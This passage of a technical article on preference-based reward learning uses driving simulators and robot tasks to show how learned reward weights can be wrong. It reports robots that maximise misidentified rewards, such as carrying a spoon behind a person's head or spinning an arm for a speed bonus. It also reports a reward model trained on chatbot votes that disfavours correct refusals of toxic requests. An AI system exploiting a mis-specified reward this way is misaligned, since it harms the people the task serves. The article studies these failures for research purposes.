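| To make progress and avoid crashes | Picks the best option |
| Nothing (every action has a reward of 0) | Acts from fixed habit |
| To do whatever the driver in fact does (reward 1, otherwise 0) | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
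| To avoid whatever the driver in fact does (reward −1, otherwise 0) | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| To be delayed and to crash | Picks the worst option |

Choosing the simplest explanation can't separate the sensible driver in the first row of the table from the one in the last row, who wants to crash and is hopeless at it. The difference matters because a competent robot that adopted the second driver's aims would cause the crash. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any compatible pair generates the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The three explanations in the middle of the table need only that program and a few extra lines. They prove that, in any programming language where a few basic operations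 add at most c to a program's length, all three are within c of the simplest compatible pair. In such a language, reversing both the planner and the reward, which turns the first driver into the last, also changes the length by at most c.

They also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the three degenerate ones, because it has to specify how far the person falls short of their aims in each situation. They offer this claim as a conjecture and support it with evidence such as people's disagreements over which choices are rational.

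Their appendix answers several objections:

- **Running time.** One could also penalise programs that run slowly. The explanation by habit runs about as fast as the behaviour itself, so it escapes the penalty.
- **Simplicity of one part.** Requiring only the reward or only the planner to be simple doesn't help, because each degenerate explanation has a trivially simple reward or a trivially simple planner.
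- **Balance.** Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but not mixtures that use one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

The result depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, but the designer would have to know beforehand which explanation was sensible.

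Another objection is that people work out each other's aims all the time. The authors reply that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong, and that these assumptions don't come from observation. They call them normative assumptions, and hope that a few modest ones would be enough when combined with sufficient data. Examining how a person makes decisions might also help. In their example, Alice stays in a poker hand either because she wants the money and trusts the odds, or because she wants Bob to win and has judged from his confidence that he will. An observer could use her decision-making process to tell which, but only if they already knew what its parts represented.

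The same ambiguity exists in pairwise choices, where the choice model takes the place of the planner. Some learners multiply every reward by a number β, which sets how decisive the person is. The probability of each answer depends on β and the reward weights w only through their product, so if both change sign, every probability stays the same. No number of answers can therefore distinguish someone who usually picks the option they like from someone with the opposite tastes who usually picks the one they dislike. Learners avoid the problem by assuming β is positive.

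A single reversed weight can arise in the same way. Suppose a participant viewing the Driver scene from above wants the car to follow the road but mistakes its front for its back. Their answers will match those of someone who sees the car correctly and wants it to face the wrong way. A researcher who concludes that the participant misread the picture relies on a belief about what drivers want.

Calling a weight implausible therefore adds an assumption that doesn't come from the choices. Adding one is acceptable in itself, since a learner can't infer any preference from choices without assuming something about how people choose. But the assumption that drivers want to follow the road is more specific than the assumption that people tend to pick what they like, so it is easier to get wrong and needs more support from outside the choices.

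### Three hard cases

A driver who pulls onto the verge to avoid a crash may still put a positive weight on staying on the road. Suppose the weights are 1 on the share of time spent on the road and −10 on having a crash. If a lorry is blocking the lane, staying on the road means a crash and a reward of 1 − 10 = −9. Pulling over avoids the crash but reduces the share of time on the road to 60%, for a reward of 0.6, so the driver pulls over. On a clear road, the same driver stays, because staying gives a reward of 1 and pulling over still gives 0.6.

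If the road weight is reversed to −1, staying on the road in the emergency gives −11 and pulling over gives −0.6, so this driver also pulls over. On the clear road the rewards are −1 and −0.6, and the driver pulls over again. A learner with a feature for crashes therefore can't infer the sign of the road weight from the emergency. Without that feature, it would mistake the sensible driver's choice for a liking for the verge. A driver with a reversed weight differs from the sensible one by preferring to leave the road even when there is nothing to gain.

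A positive weight doesn't make every trade-off acceptable. Someone who would cut across the verge to save two seconds may still put a positive but very small weight on staying on the road. Leaving the road is acceptable when it is the lesser harm, which depends on the sizes of the weights and on whether anyone is standing on the verge.

Rally drivers regularly slide through gravel corners with the car at a sharp angle to the road. If they do it only to get through the corner faster, they would show no preference for the slide in a query where both trajectories take the same time. If they also enjoy sliding, they may have a negative heading weight. That preference has an obvious point, and acting on it on a closed course breaks no traffic law. Driving the same way on a public road could kill someone, so whether the preference is acceptable depends on where the car is.

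A passenger who likes longer trips has a negative weight on progress, though this may look like a mistake. The passenger may enjoy the view or have no other time to read. If so, the weight stands in for features that the engineer left out, and a longer trip with no view and nothing to read would have no appeal. Other passengers may simply like being driven, and some travellers in studies of transport choices do seem to like delay. The preference is unusual and may inconvenience people waiting for the passenger, but it is not inconsistent, pointless or dangerous. A robot required to give progress a positive weight would be wrong about this passenger, however many questions it asked.

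## What people choose when they compare ways of driving

Odd preferences seem uncommon among people who have answered driving queries. Sadigh and colleagues tested their method on real and simulated participants, and the participants' weights were similar. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) write in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* that those weights produced safe driving, but that the best trajectories for different people were almost indistinguishable.

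### Ten drivers, two of them unusual

Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, asked ten people to answer 150 Driver queries each. The participants were aged 18 to 53 and had never used the simulator (Bıyık et al., 2024). Eight of the ten had similar weights, which described ordinary driving. If ten users' weights were drawn uniformly from the sphere, fewer than one user on average would have sensible signs on all four features. About 70 answers were enough for the car to drive sensibly in a test where the program fixed the car's speed and chose only the steering.

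Some of this agreement probably arose because the researchers told participants to aim for safe and efficient driving, so the answers partly measure how well people followed that instruction. In a second task, a robot tossed an object towards two baskets, and participants were free to prefer either one. Their weights fell into four groups, so the method could detect differences when people had a reason to differ.

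The other two drivers disagreed with the rest about collisions. One preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road. The second regarded some collisions as near misses and thought them acceptable if the car kept its speed. The estimates of these two people's weights were also less certain than the estimates for the others.

Someone can prefer a collision even when their reward weights all have sensible signs. Suppose one trajectory stays near the lane centre but hits the other car, and averages 0.9 on lane keeping and 0.5 on closeness. Another leaves the road and averages 0.4 and 0.1. If speed and heading are equal, someone with a weight of 0.6 on lane keeping and −0.6 on closeness gives the collision a reward of 0.24 and the other trajectory 0.18. The collision gets the higher reward because the closeness weight is too small relative to the lane-keeping weight.

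The participant may not have wanted collisions either. The trajectories came from random steering and acceleration, so many queries must have offered two bad options. Choosing the crash in such a query shows only that leaving the road seemed worse. Bıyık and Sadigh suggest that both people may have a more aggressive driving style. That is a better explanation for the person who wanted to keep their speed than for the one who wanted to stay on the road.

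Some of the disagreement about near misses may be over what happened on the screen. If someone makes a choice thinking that two cars narrowly missed each other, a learner that computes closeness from the cars' positions will wrongly treat that choice as accepting a collision.

A follow-up question can help with this kind of ambiguity. Basu (2019), in *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, tested queries in which people chose a trajectory and then named the feature most responsible for their choice. Most participants preferred the driving learned this way to driving learned from choices alone, and it appeared safer. The question would help less if someone had misread the picture, because they would sincerely explain a choice based on something that didn't happen.

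### Adding a feature to tell people apart

Katz and colleagues suspected that drivers looked alike because the four usual features couldn't express how they differed. They recruited 15 licensed drivers. Each answered 100 queries that the program chose based on their earlier answers, then 75 that were the same for everyone.

The researchers also wanted the queries to look more like driving. In their example of a pair chosen by information gain, one trajectory has the car repeatedly crash into the other vehicle, and the alternative has it drive off the road and back up. Their own program instead picked two likely but different sets of weights and showed the best trajectory under each. They recorded all four features so that higher values were better, and they allowed no negative weights, so we can't tell from the study how many participants would have received a negative weight without that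 limit.

With the four features alone, the best trajectories were nearly identical for 14 of the 15 people. The exception was participant 13, who had often chosen trajectories that went backwards. Their best trajectory began in reverse, even though every weight had the expected sign. A likely explanation is that backing away from the other car improves the collision-avoidance feature and leaves the heading feature unchanged, because the car still points along the road. If the weight on avoiding the other car is large enough compared with the weight on speed, reversing can score highest.

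The researchers then added a fifth feature, which a small neural network learned separately for each person. Its inputs were the car's sideways position, heading and speed, and its distance from the other car. They trained each network on 70 of the person's answers and used another 30 to select the best versions. On the 75 shared queries, the extra feature improved predictions by 2% to 21% for everyone except participant 3, whose answers were already the easiest to predict with the original features. The smallest gains amount to only one or two answers.

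The new trajectories varied more between people, and all of them stayed on the road and avoided collisions except participant 3's, for whom the training had failed. So the extra flexibility captured real differences between people, but it led to an unsafe trajectory for participant 3, where the simpler model had produced a safe one.

Some of the learned features would look strange on their own. For participant 1, the feature was highest when the car was just to the left of the other vehicle. After the researchers added an input for whether the gap between the cars was growing, the feature also favoured being in front. For a few other participants, the learned feature favoured turning right, but a large weight on the ordinary heading feature cancelled this out.

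### Do preferences change with mood?

A driver may let another car merge, get annoyed when it cuts in sharply, and speed up to block the next one. A single set of weights would make these choices look inconsistent. Basu, Bıyık and colleagues therefore gave each person two sets of weights, one for each mood, and added parameters for how events on the road change the mood (*Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, 2019).

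In each of their queries, the person watched an opening trajectory, chose between two continuations of it, and then chose between two continuations of the one they had picked. The reward used the four features from Driver and a fifth feature that penalized being close to the edge of the road.

Ten people took part in the user study. The researchers first learned a general model from 50 three-part queries, though they don't identify who answered them. They then used its posterior as the starting belief for each participant, so each session began with estimated preferences close to legal driving.

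To test the result, the researchers showed participants an opening trajectory followed by five possible continuations. For each one, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed with the statement "I would like to ride this car." Two continuations were best under the participant's learned weights, one for each mood. Two more came from those weights with random noise added, and the fifth came from weights with much more noise.

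Noise can reverse a weight, so the researchers limited the weights for staying on the road and avoiding other cars in the altered versions, in "an attempt to ensure legally correct driving". They don't report the limits, and they mention none for the learned weights, which depended on the participant's answers and the starting belief.

Bıyık's doctoral thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), retells the study and gives the standard deviation of the noise as a multiple of the learned vector's length, so we can estimate how often the noise would reverse a weight's sign. With five features and a vector of length one, a typical weight has a size of about 0.45.

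| Weights used for the trajectory | Standard deviation of the noise | Chance of reversing a typical weight without limits | Reported limits | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, one set per mood | None | 0% | None | Highest |
| Altered, one set per mood | 0.5 × length | 19% | On road and collision weights | Low |
| Random | 2 × length | 41% | None | Lowest |

Without the limits, about one in three altered versions would have reversed the road weight, the collision weight or both, if both weights were of typical size.

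The ratings are direct evidence that people don't want to ride in a car that drives using largely random weights. They are weaker evidence that the learner had found each person's own tastes, because nobody rated a trajectory from the general model or from another participant's weights. The learned trajectories may have been rated higher only because they showed good driving.

Bıyık calls the study's evidence on whether moods change preferences inconclusive. For each person, the two sets of weights gave average rewards that differed by only 6% to 12%, and which trajectory people rated highest didn't depend significantly on the mood. One possible reason is that a simple simulator doesn't make anyone angry or frustrated.

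Basu and colleagues also point out that legal driving is "a very small subset of all the reward space". They found that most of the queries went into locating this region, leaving too few to separate two moods within it. They don't measure the region's size. Only 1 in 32 directions in the reward space has sensible signs on all five features, though signs alone don't determine how well a car drives.

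### Agreement on collisions, disagreement on the road

Participants in the moods study largely agreed in putting a large negative weight on closeness to other cars and a large positive weight on speed. Their weights for keeping to the lane centre, following the road and staying away from its edge varied much more. A footnote describes the speed feature as deviation from the maximum allowed speed, but the researchers read the positive weight as a preference for efficient driving, so the feature presumably rises as the car approaches that speed.

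The learner started from the same general model for each person, which would tend to pull people's weights together. This may explain some of the agreement, but it can't easily explain the disagreement.

A designer who wants to rule out driving off the road could fix the road weight in advance, but people seem to differ on that weight. Fixing it would override more of these participants than fixing the collision weight, which would override few.

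The conflict may be smaller than it looks. The study reports a wide spread of weights but not how many people had a reversed weight. Two people can both want to stay on the road but disagree about how closely to follow the middle of a lane. The three road features also overlap, so different combinations of weights can produce similar driving. If people differ mainly in how much they care about road position, a rule that only prevents negative weights would preserve most of the variation.

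A very large road weight can make a collision preferable to leaving the road. The participant who preferred the crash would satisfy a rule that required a strong preference for staying on the road. Any limit on the road weight therefore has to depend on the collision weight.

In another study in her thesis, Basu tested whether people want a car to drive as they do. Participants drove a simulated 9.6-mile course. They later compared their own style with a more defensive one and a more aggressive one, without knowing which was theirs. They tended to prefer the more defensive style and mistakenly thought it was their own, so a car that copied their driving would have been less cautious than they wanted.

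All this evidence comes from small groups of people looking at simulated traffic, where a crash hurts nobody. The studies with reported numbers had 10, 10 and 15 participants and used versions of the same simple simulator with similar features. If one driver in twenty wanted to leave the road, a random sample of ten would include none of them 60% of the time. The results suggest that randomly drawn users are a poor model of typical drivers, but they can't establish how common unusual drivers are.

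Outside driving, an unsafe preference is common in a much larger set of choices, the votes on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots and pick the better one. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used a program to find features that distinguish paired answers and estimated how each one affects the vote, controlling for length. Refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the clearest cases, the refusal was a correct response to a toxic request, and voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer. In HH-RLHF, another set of human comparisons, complying with a violent or illegal request instead lowered the chance of winning by 14 points. A model trained to predict the LMArena votes chose the safe answer in only 8.9% of cases on a safety test, where guessing would score 25%. When Movva and colleagues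 reversed the votes in the 1,000 pairs that most strongly showed the preference against refusals, the score rose to 46.2% with no significant loss on other tests. More votes from the same users would not have had this effect, because the model had learned their preference correctly.

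## How sensible answers can produce unsafe weights

A learner can also arrive at unsafe weights when the person's preferences are ordinary. Suppose a driver likes to make good time, dislikes leaving the road, and answers every query accordingly. The car may still learn to drive on the verge if the queries were too few or badly chosen, the engineer left out a feature, or the driver overlooked one. Researchers usually check a learned reward by how accurately it predicts answers they held back from the learner, and that check misses most of these faults.

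### Too few answers

In the road example, one choice still left a 44% chance that the driver wanted to be off the road, and ten more might not rule this out. Suppose ten pairs of trajectories differ only in road time, each by 0.4, and the driver has a weight of 0.8 on road time. The reward gap is 0.32, so under the logistic model the driver picks the better trajectory only 58% of the time. The driver then has a 20% chance of picking the worse trajectory in most of the ten pairs, in which case a learner that started from a uniform prior would infer that the driver probably wants to be off the road. If every reward were ten times larger, the driver would choose correctly 96% of the time, and the learner would almost never make this mistake.

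When people answer without error, an exact test can show whether their answers determine how a pair of trajectories ranks. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) compute the smallest and largest reward gap between the two trajectories that any weights in the feasible set allow. If both gaps have the same sign, all the feasible weights rank the pair the same way. If the signs differ, the answers don't yet determine the ranking.

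Trajectories C and D from the earlier table make a good test pair because both finish the route, C on the road and D on the verge, so the reward gap between them is the road weight. After the driver has chosen A over B, that weight can still be anything from −0.45 to 1, so a planner choosing between C and D is relying on its prior. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use this calculation to pick the next query, but an engineer could also run it before letting the car drive.

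When the answers are noisy, the nearest equivalent is to refit the weights with a different prior. If the sign of the road weight changes, the answers did not determine it.

### Queries that never differ on the feature

If both trajectories in every pair spend the same time on the road, the road weight is always multiplied by zero, so the answers give no information about it, however many there are. Under a uniform prior, its average stays at zero. The car then treats the road and the verge as equally good, so it will cross the verge to save a tenth of a second.

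Sensible answers can easily produce unsafe weights when the queries contain only good behaviour. An engineer might build the queries from recordings of competent drivers, or use a real robot with a safety filter that blocks dangerous movements. *Asking Smarter Questions* showed people simulated trajectories because running arbitrary ones on the robot would have been unsafe without a filter, and with a filter people would have seen only acceptable behaviour.

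Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that a shortage of examples of bad behaviour has led larger reward models to give rewards that are too high. They tested three models that use video to score how well a robot is doing its task. On simple jobs such as picking up an object, the models matched human evaluators' rankings of pairs of attempts 72% to 77% of the time. On jobs that involve a tool, the figure fell to between 52% and 62%, where guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high rewards.

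The researchers then gave one of the models examples of failure. Written descriptions hardly helped, but adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding a score for each moment of the failed attempt improved it by about 10% even on the hardest ones. This partly supports their explanation, but the model was general-purpose and had not been trained on robot rewards, so it may also have lacked practice.

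With a linear reward, an engineer can find this gap before anyone answers a query, by calculating how much each feature differs between the two options in each planned pair. A feature that never differs will get its weight from the prior.

### Features that move together

Two features can each vary a great deal and still be impossible to tell apart. In this example, the second feature measures time *off* the road, so its sensible weight is negative. In every query, the faster trajectory saves time by cutting corners, so it also spends more time off the road. After each feature is rescaled by its typical spread, the faster trajectory differs from the slower one by (+1, +1). The driver's true weights are (2, −1), so they value speed twice as much as they dislike leaving the road.

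The faster trajectory has a reward advantage of 2 − 1 = 1, so a driver who makes no mistakes chooses it every time. Each of these choices implies only that

w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0,

and the hundredth choice adds nothing to the first. On the unit circle, the directions from −45 to 135 degrees remain. The driver's own direction, at about −27 degrees, is among them, but three quarters of the remaining directions reward leaving the road. The average points to 45 degrees, so a learner with a uniform prior settles on equal positive weights. These weights predict every one of the driver's answers, and their similarity to the true weights is 0.32.

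The table scales the learned weights to (1, 1) to make the rewards easier to compare.

| Trajectory | Speed | Time off the road | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, on the road | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast, off the road | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fast, on the road | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Slow, off the road | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The driver's queries contained only the kinds of trajectory in the first two rows, and both rewards rank those the same way. On a straight, empty road, all four kinds are possible. The driver would go fast and stay on the road, but the learned reward makes the car drive fast on the verge. It even scores a slow car on the verge above a slow car on the road, although leaving the road has no benefit here.

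The problem remains when the driver's answers are noisy. Suppose the driver follows the logistic rule and the learner somehow knows that the weights have a length of √5. With unlimited answers, the learner can infer from the driver's 73% rate of choosing the faster trajectory that the two weights add up to 1. Only (2, −1) and (−1, 2) fit, and the second describes someone who dislikes speed and loves the verge. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), so the learner again rewards both features equally.

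One well-chosen query narrows the possible weights far more. If the driver compares two equally fast trajectories and picks the one on the road, only the directions from −45 to 0 degrees remain. The new average has a similarity above 0.99 to the true weights.

Real features are seldom perfectly correlated, but a strong correlation still slows learning. When the differences on two equally variable features have a correlation of 0.9, people's answers carry roughly 19 times as much information about the sum of the weights as about the gap between them. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) measured the effect with chatbot responses whose simulated ratings depended on how truthful they were and how well they followed instructions. They trained reward models on data with different correlations between the two qualities, then tested them on responses where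 the correlation was negative.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy after the correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on similar data barely changes, so a held-out test gives little warning. In the full dataset these answers came from, the correlation was 0.63. An engineer can check for the problem directly by calculating the correlations between feature differences across the queries. With more than two features, a principal component analysis will find any combination that hardly varies.

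### Accurate predictions, bad behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) had already shown that a reward with high test accuracy can fail badly. In its three simulated tasks, a robot arm reaches for a target, feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on someone's arm. A program used a known reward to choose between the trajectories in 52,326 pairs, and a neural network learned a reward from those choices. The researchers then trained one robot to maximise the learned reward and another to maximise the known one.

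| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The feeding robot failed for the same reason as the car in the example above. In most training trajectories, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The distance to the mouth was therefore correlated with the *signed* distance, which is positive in front of the mouth, zero at the mouth and negative behind it. The network rewarded a lower signed distance, so the robot could earn more reward by carrying the spoon past the person's mouth and behind their head.

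In the reaching task, faster joint movement was weakly correlated with higher reward in the training data, so the network gave speed a small bonus. The robot then folded its arm and spun it much faster than in any trajectory the network had learned from, and at that speed the bonus outweighed the reward for reaching the target. A linear reward has the same weakness, since even a tiny weight matters a great deal once the planner makes the feature very large. Comparing each feature's range in the planned behaviour with its range in the queries would expose this problem.

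Tien and colleagues tried several remedies. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved reaching. It didn't help with feeding, because the true reward depended on the position of the spoon. Penalising the robot for straying from the training data made its behaviour worse. They also couldn't rely on accuracy to pick the better model, because some networks with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse behaviour than networks with 98.5% that had learned from less data.

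### Asking people for their reasons

If a choice doesn't reveal which feature mattered, researchers can ask the person who made it. In Basu's driving study, people named the feature most responsible for each choice. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to reasons in ordinary sentences, such as "because it avoids collisions".

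The method represents each trajectory and the reason for the choice as lists of numbers. It splits each trajectory's list into a part that points in the same direction as the reason and a part at right angles to it. Training pushes the first part to account for the choice. In the stricter of two versions, training also pushes the second part to contribute the same reward to both trajectories, so that incidental differences can't explain the choice.

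To test this, the researchers had a simulated robot handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube always had the same colour within each training task, and the researchers swapped the colours for the test. A model that learned only from choices in the picking task ranked 54% of the test pairs correctly. Adding a second task, in which the larger cube had the other colour, raised accuracy to 60%. Adding reasons for the choices as well raised it to 82%, or to 78% when only a quarter of the choices came with a reason.

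The gain was larger when the model had to work from camera images. With choices alone, its accuracy on the picking task was 17%, worse than guessing, because it relied on colour. Adding reasons raised this to 71%. But when the model learned four tasks without images, reasons improved accuracy on picking from 71% to 77% and reduced it on pulling from 91% to 86%.

A program wrote all the reasons in these experiments, and in the cube tasks it always named the feature that had decided the choice. People may be less reliable. Even an honest reason can leave out what matters for safety. The driver with weights (2, −1) chose the faster trajectory in spite of the verge, but would say only "because it's faster". A learner that took this at face value would attribute the choice entirely to speed. That would remove the reward for leaving the road but wouldn't add a penalty, so the road weight would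 end up near zero instead of −1.

Varying the features separately avoids that problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend designing comparisons this way instead of relying on existing data. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues draw each feature's value independently and ask about the resulting lists of numbers. Many of these lists describe trajectories that could never happen. The experiments used answers from programs and language models, so it is unclear how well people would handle such questions.

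Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, change the scene instead. In one test, a robot arm had to avoid a laptop beside a harmless cup. When the researchers corrected the arm's path, none of their models could identify which object mattered. When they moved the laptop and replayed the same arm movement, one model learned to avoid the laptop, and two others avoided too wide an area. The test was small, and the researchers supplied all the corrections themselves.

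### A missing feature

Asking a better question about speed and road time won't help if the driver is thinking about something else. Suppose the driver moves onto the verge to give cyclists more room, and no feature measures that room. The driver has a weight of 3 on room for cyclists and −1 on time off the road. If each extra unit of time off the road comes with s extra units of room, the driver's reward changes by

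−1 + 3s

for every unit of time off the road. The learner attributes all of this to the only feature it has. Once s is greater than one third, the road weight comes out positive, and the car will drive on the verge even when there are no cyclists. Travel researchers face a similar problem when their surveys leave out something that passengers care about, such as comfort.

One defence is to check how well the known features explain what a person does. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), people push a robot arm to correct its path, and the robot learns less from a push that its features explain poorly. This reduced unintended learning from irrelevant pushes and did no harm when the pushes were relevant. For pairwise choices, an engineer could show some pairs twice. If a person gives the same answers both times but the learner can't predict them, the person probably cares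 about something that no feature measures.

This defence fails when a known feature is correlated with the missing one. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes people who guided a robot arm away from their own bodies. The robot had a feature for distance from a laptop but none for distance from the person. Since many of the movements also led away from the laptop, the robot learned to avoid the laptop, and further demonstrations of this kind made it more confident. It avoided this mistake only when people kept the arm away from themselves regardless of where the laptop was. The equivalent in the driving example is to remove the cyclists from the scene and ask again.

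Tien and colleagues found that reward learning could fail badly when a feature was missing, even if the robot didn't need that feature to do the task. In a separate comparison on the feeding task, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward network had information about the food, and 4.0% of the time when it didn't. Without that information, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot with the same limited information but the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the missing information impaired reward learning, not the robot's ability to control the arm.

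### A feature the person overlooked

Even if the engineer includes the right feature and varies it properly, the person may not notice it. Someone watching a small simulated car from above might compare how far it gets in each trajectory and miss that two of its wheels are on the grass.

The choice model in *Asking Smarter Questions* represents this by giving each feature an attention value β as well as a weight:

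P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ βᵢwᵢ(φᵢ(A) − φᵢ(B)))).

If β is zero for a feature, the person answers as though it didn't exist, whatever its weight. A learner that assumes full attention will misinterpret those answers. Suppose a driver with weights (2, −1) compares two trajectories, and the faster one also spends much more time off the road, with differences of (+1, +3). The driver would reject the faster trajectory if paying full attention, because its advantage is 2 − 3 = −1, but picks it when overlooking the time off the road. The learner then infers that w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 0, which rules out the driver's true weights.

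This is harder to detect than a shortage of answers or a feature that never varies. In those cases the posterior over the road weight stays wide, which an engineer can see. Here, every further answer narrows the posterior around the wrong value. If speed and time off the road vary independently, that value is zero, meaning that the driver doesn't care about staying on the road.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) looks for features that people neglect when they demonstrate a task. A person who takes care to keep a cup upright will do so in every demonstration, so the cup's angle hardly varies. If the distance from a laptop varies widely, the person either didn't care about it or didn't pay attention to it. To decide how much variation is suspicious, the researchers simulate robots that try to control each feature and robots that don't. The demonstrations can't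 show whether the person was indifferent or inattentive, so the robot names the feature and asks for new demonstrations with that feature in mind.

People who only choose between trajectories produce no movements of their own, so the test can't be applied to them directly. But an engineer can repeat a query and point out the feature. If the driver now picks the trajectory that stays on the road, they probably overlooked the feature the first time. In a study with 12 people who answered pairwise queries, naming the neglected feature significantly improved the learned reward. Naming a feature can also distort the answers, and one participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

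### What unlimited answers would settle

More answers can solve some of these problems but not all. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out what a learner could know from infinitely many answers. They assume the choice model is correct, so they don't address the difficulty of telling a preference from a mistake. Their reward function can assign any number to each transition, which consists of a state, an action and the next state.

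If people compare complete trajectories and answer by the logistic rule, their comparisons leave two things about the reward undetermined. The first is whether it adds a bonus whenever the car enters a certain state and subtracts it, with suitable discounting, when the car leaves. These changes are harmless because they never affect which behaviour is best. Over a complete trajectory they cancel, apart from an amount that is the same for every trajectory. The second is the reward for any transition that the car cannot reach, which can have any value.

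If people never make mistakes, their choices reveal only the order of the trajectories. If their choices follow a logistic model, their error rate also shows how far apart the rewards are. Comparing short pieces of behaviour, down to single steps, reveals more than comparing complete trajectories, and with logistic choices it determines the reward of every physically possible transition.

A wrong reward for an unreachable transition causes no trouble until the environment changes. Suppose the training simulator has a solid barrier between the road and the verge. The learned reward could give 100 points for reaching the verge, and neither the answers nor the car's behaviour in the simulator would reveal it. On a road without a barrier, the car would drive straight onto the verge.

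Demonstrations narrow down the rewards even less. Suppose a driver takes a bend at a speed that keeps the car on the road nine times in ten and otherwise puts it on the verge. The true rewards are 0 for staying on the road and −10 for the verge, which average −1. Rewards of −2 for the road and +8 for the verge also average −1, so an expert who maximises average reward would drive the same way under both. On ice, where the odds are reversed, the true rewards average −9 and the false ones average +7. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a learner can observe only such averages, the reward it infers for a new environment can take any value wherever the odds have changed. Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem because people see which outcome occurred and can say that they prefer the road.

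Assuming a linear reward further limits which rewards fit the answers, because the same weights apply everywhere and what the learner finds out about one verge carries over to the next. But the learner still can't use the answers to distinguish between weights that give the same reward gap in every query. In the corner-cutting example, weights of the form (2 − t, −1 + t) fit equally well for every value of t. They also produce the same driving if the only options are to go slowly on the road or fast across the verge. If the car can also go fast without leaving the road, different values of t can lead to different driving.

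A second environment can supply the missing contrast. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier proofs that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can be enough to learn a reward that transfers to others. The paper's method chooses the environments where the expert should demonstrate, and it learned equally transferable rewards with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. For the corner-cutting driver, a straight road would be different enough. The guarantees assume that the expert's reward is linear in features the learner already has, so they don't extend to the driver who was making room for cyclists.

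## Limiting the sign and size of the weights

The simplest way to stop a learner from rewarding time off the road is to forbid a positive weight on it. In the corner-cutting example, most of the weights that fitted the driver's answers rewarded leaving the road. If the engineer also forbids a negative weight on speed, the two constraints leave the same weights as one well-chosen query did. They take none of the driver's time and work even if no query separates the two features.

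### Setting the limits

The engineer first turns every feature round so that more is better. In Driver, this means recording the negatives of the two penalty features. The sign limit is then the same for every feature:

wᵢ ≥ 0.

The engineer can also give each weight a lower bound lᵢ and an upper bound uᵢ. Wilde and colleagues include such bounds in their maximum-regret method. They work with costs, but the same idea can be written for rewards. If Aₖ is the trajectory the person chose in query k and Bₖ is the one they rejected, the feasible set is

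F = {w : lᵢ ≤ wᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every feature i, and w · (φ(Aₖ) − φ(Bₖ)) ≥ 0 for every answer k}.

The bounds on the weights form a box, and each answer rules out part of it. Bounds don't necessarily exclude implausible preferences. If the weight vector has length one, bounds of −1 and 1 allow every direction, including that of a driver who wants the car not to follow the road.

An engineer who limits the sign of a weight is in effect answering a query in advance for everyone. For example, requiring a non-negative road weight has the same effect as choosing trajectory C, which finishes the route on the road, over trajectory D, which finishes it on the verge.

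### How many questions the limits save

Each sign limit halves the sphere of possible weights, so the four limits in Driver leave a sixteenth of it. An answer can at best halve what remains, so shrinking the sphere as much would take at least four perfectly chosen, error-free answers. That is a considerable number when each person answers so few queries.

A formula in Shi and Knox (2026), *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, gives a similar count. Their method invents pairs of trajectories so that each answer cuts through the middle of the feasible set. For n features, the number of queries it needs grows in proportion to

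n log κ, where κ = nR/ε.

Here R is the size of the starting region and ε is the error the engineer will tolerate. Shi and Knox start from the positive unit cube, where every weight is between 0 and 1, and recommend the cube from −1 to 1 if negative weights are needed. The second cube's sides are twice as long, which doubles κ. With logarithms to base 2, this adds one query per feature, times an unspecified constant.

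### Knowing which way is better

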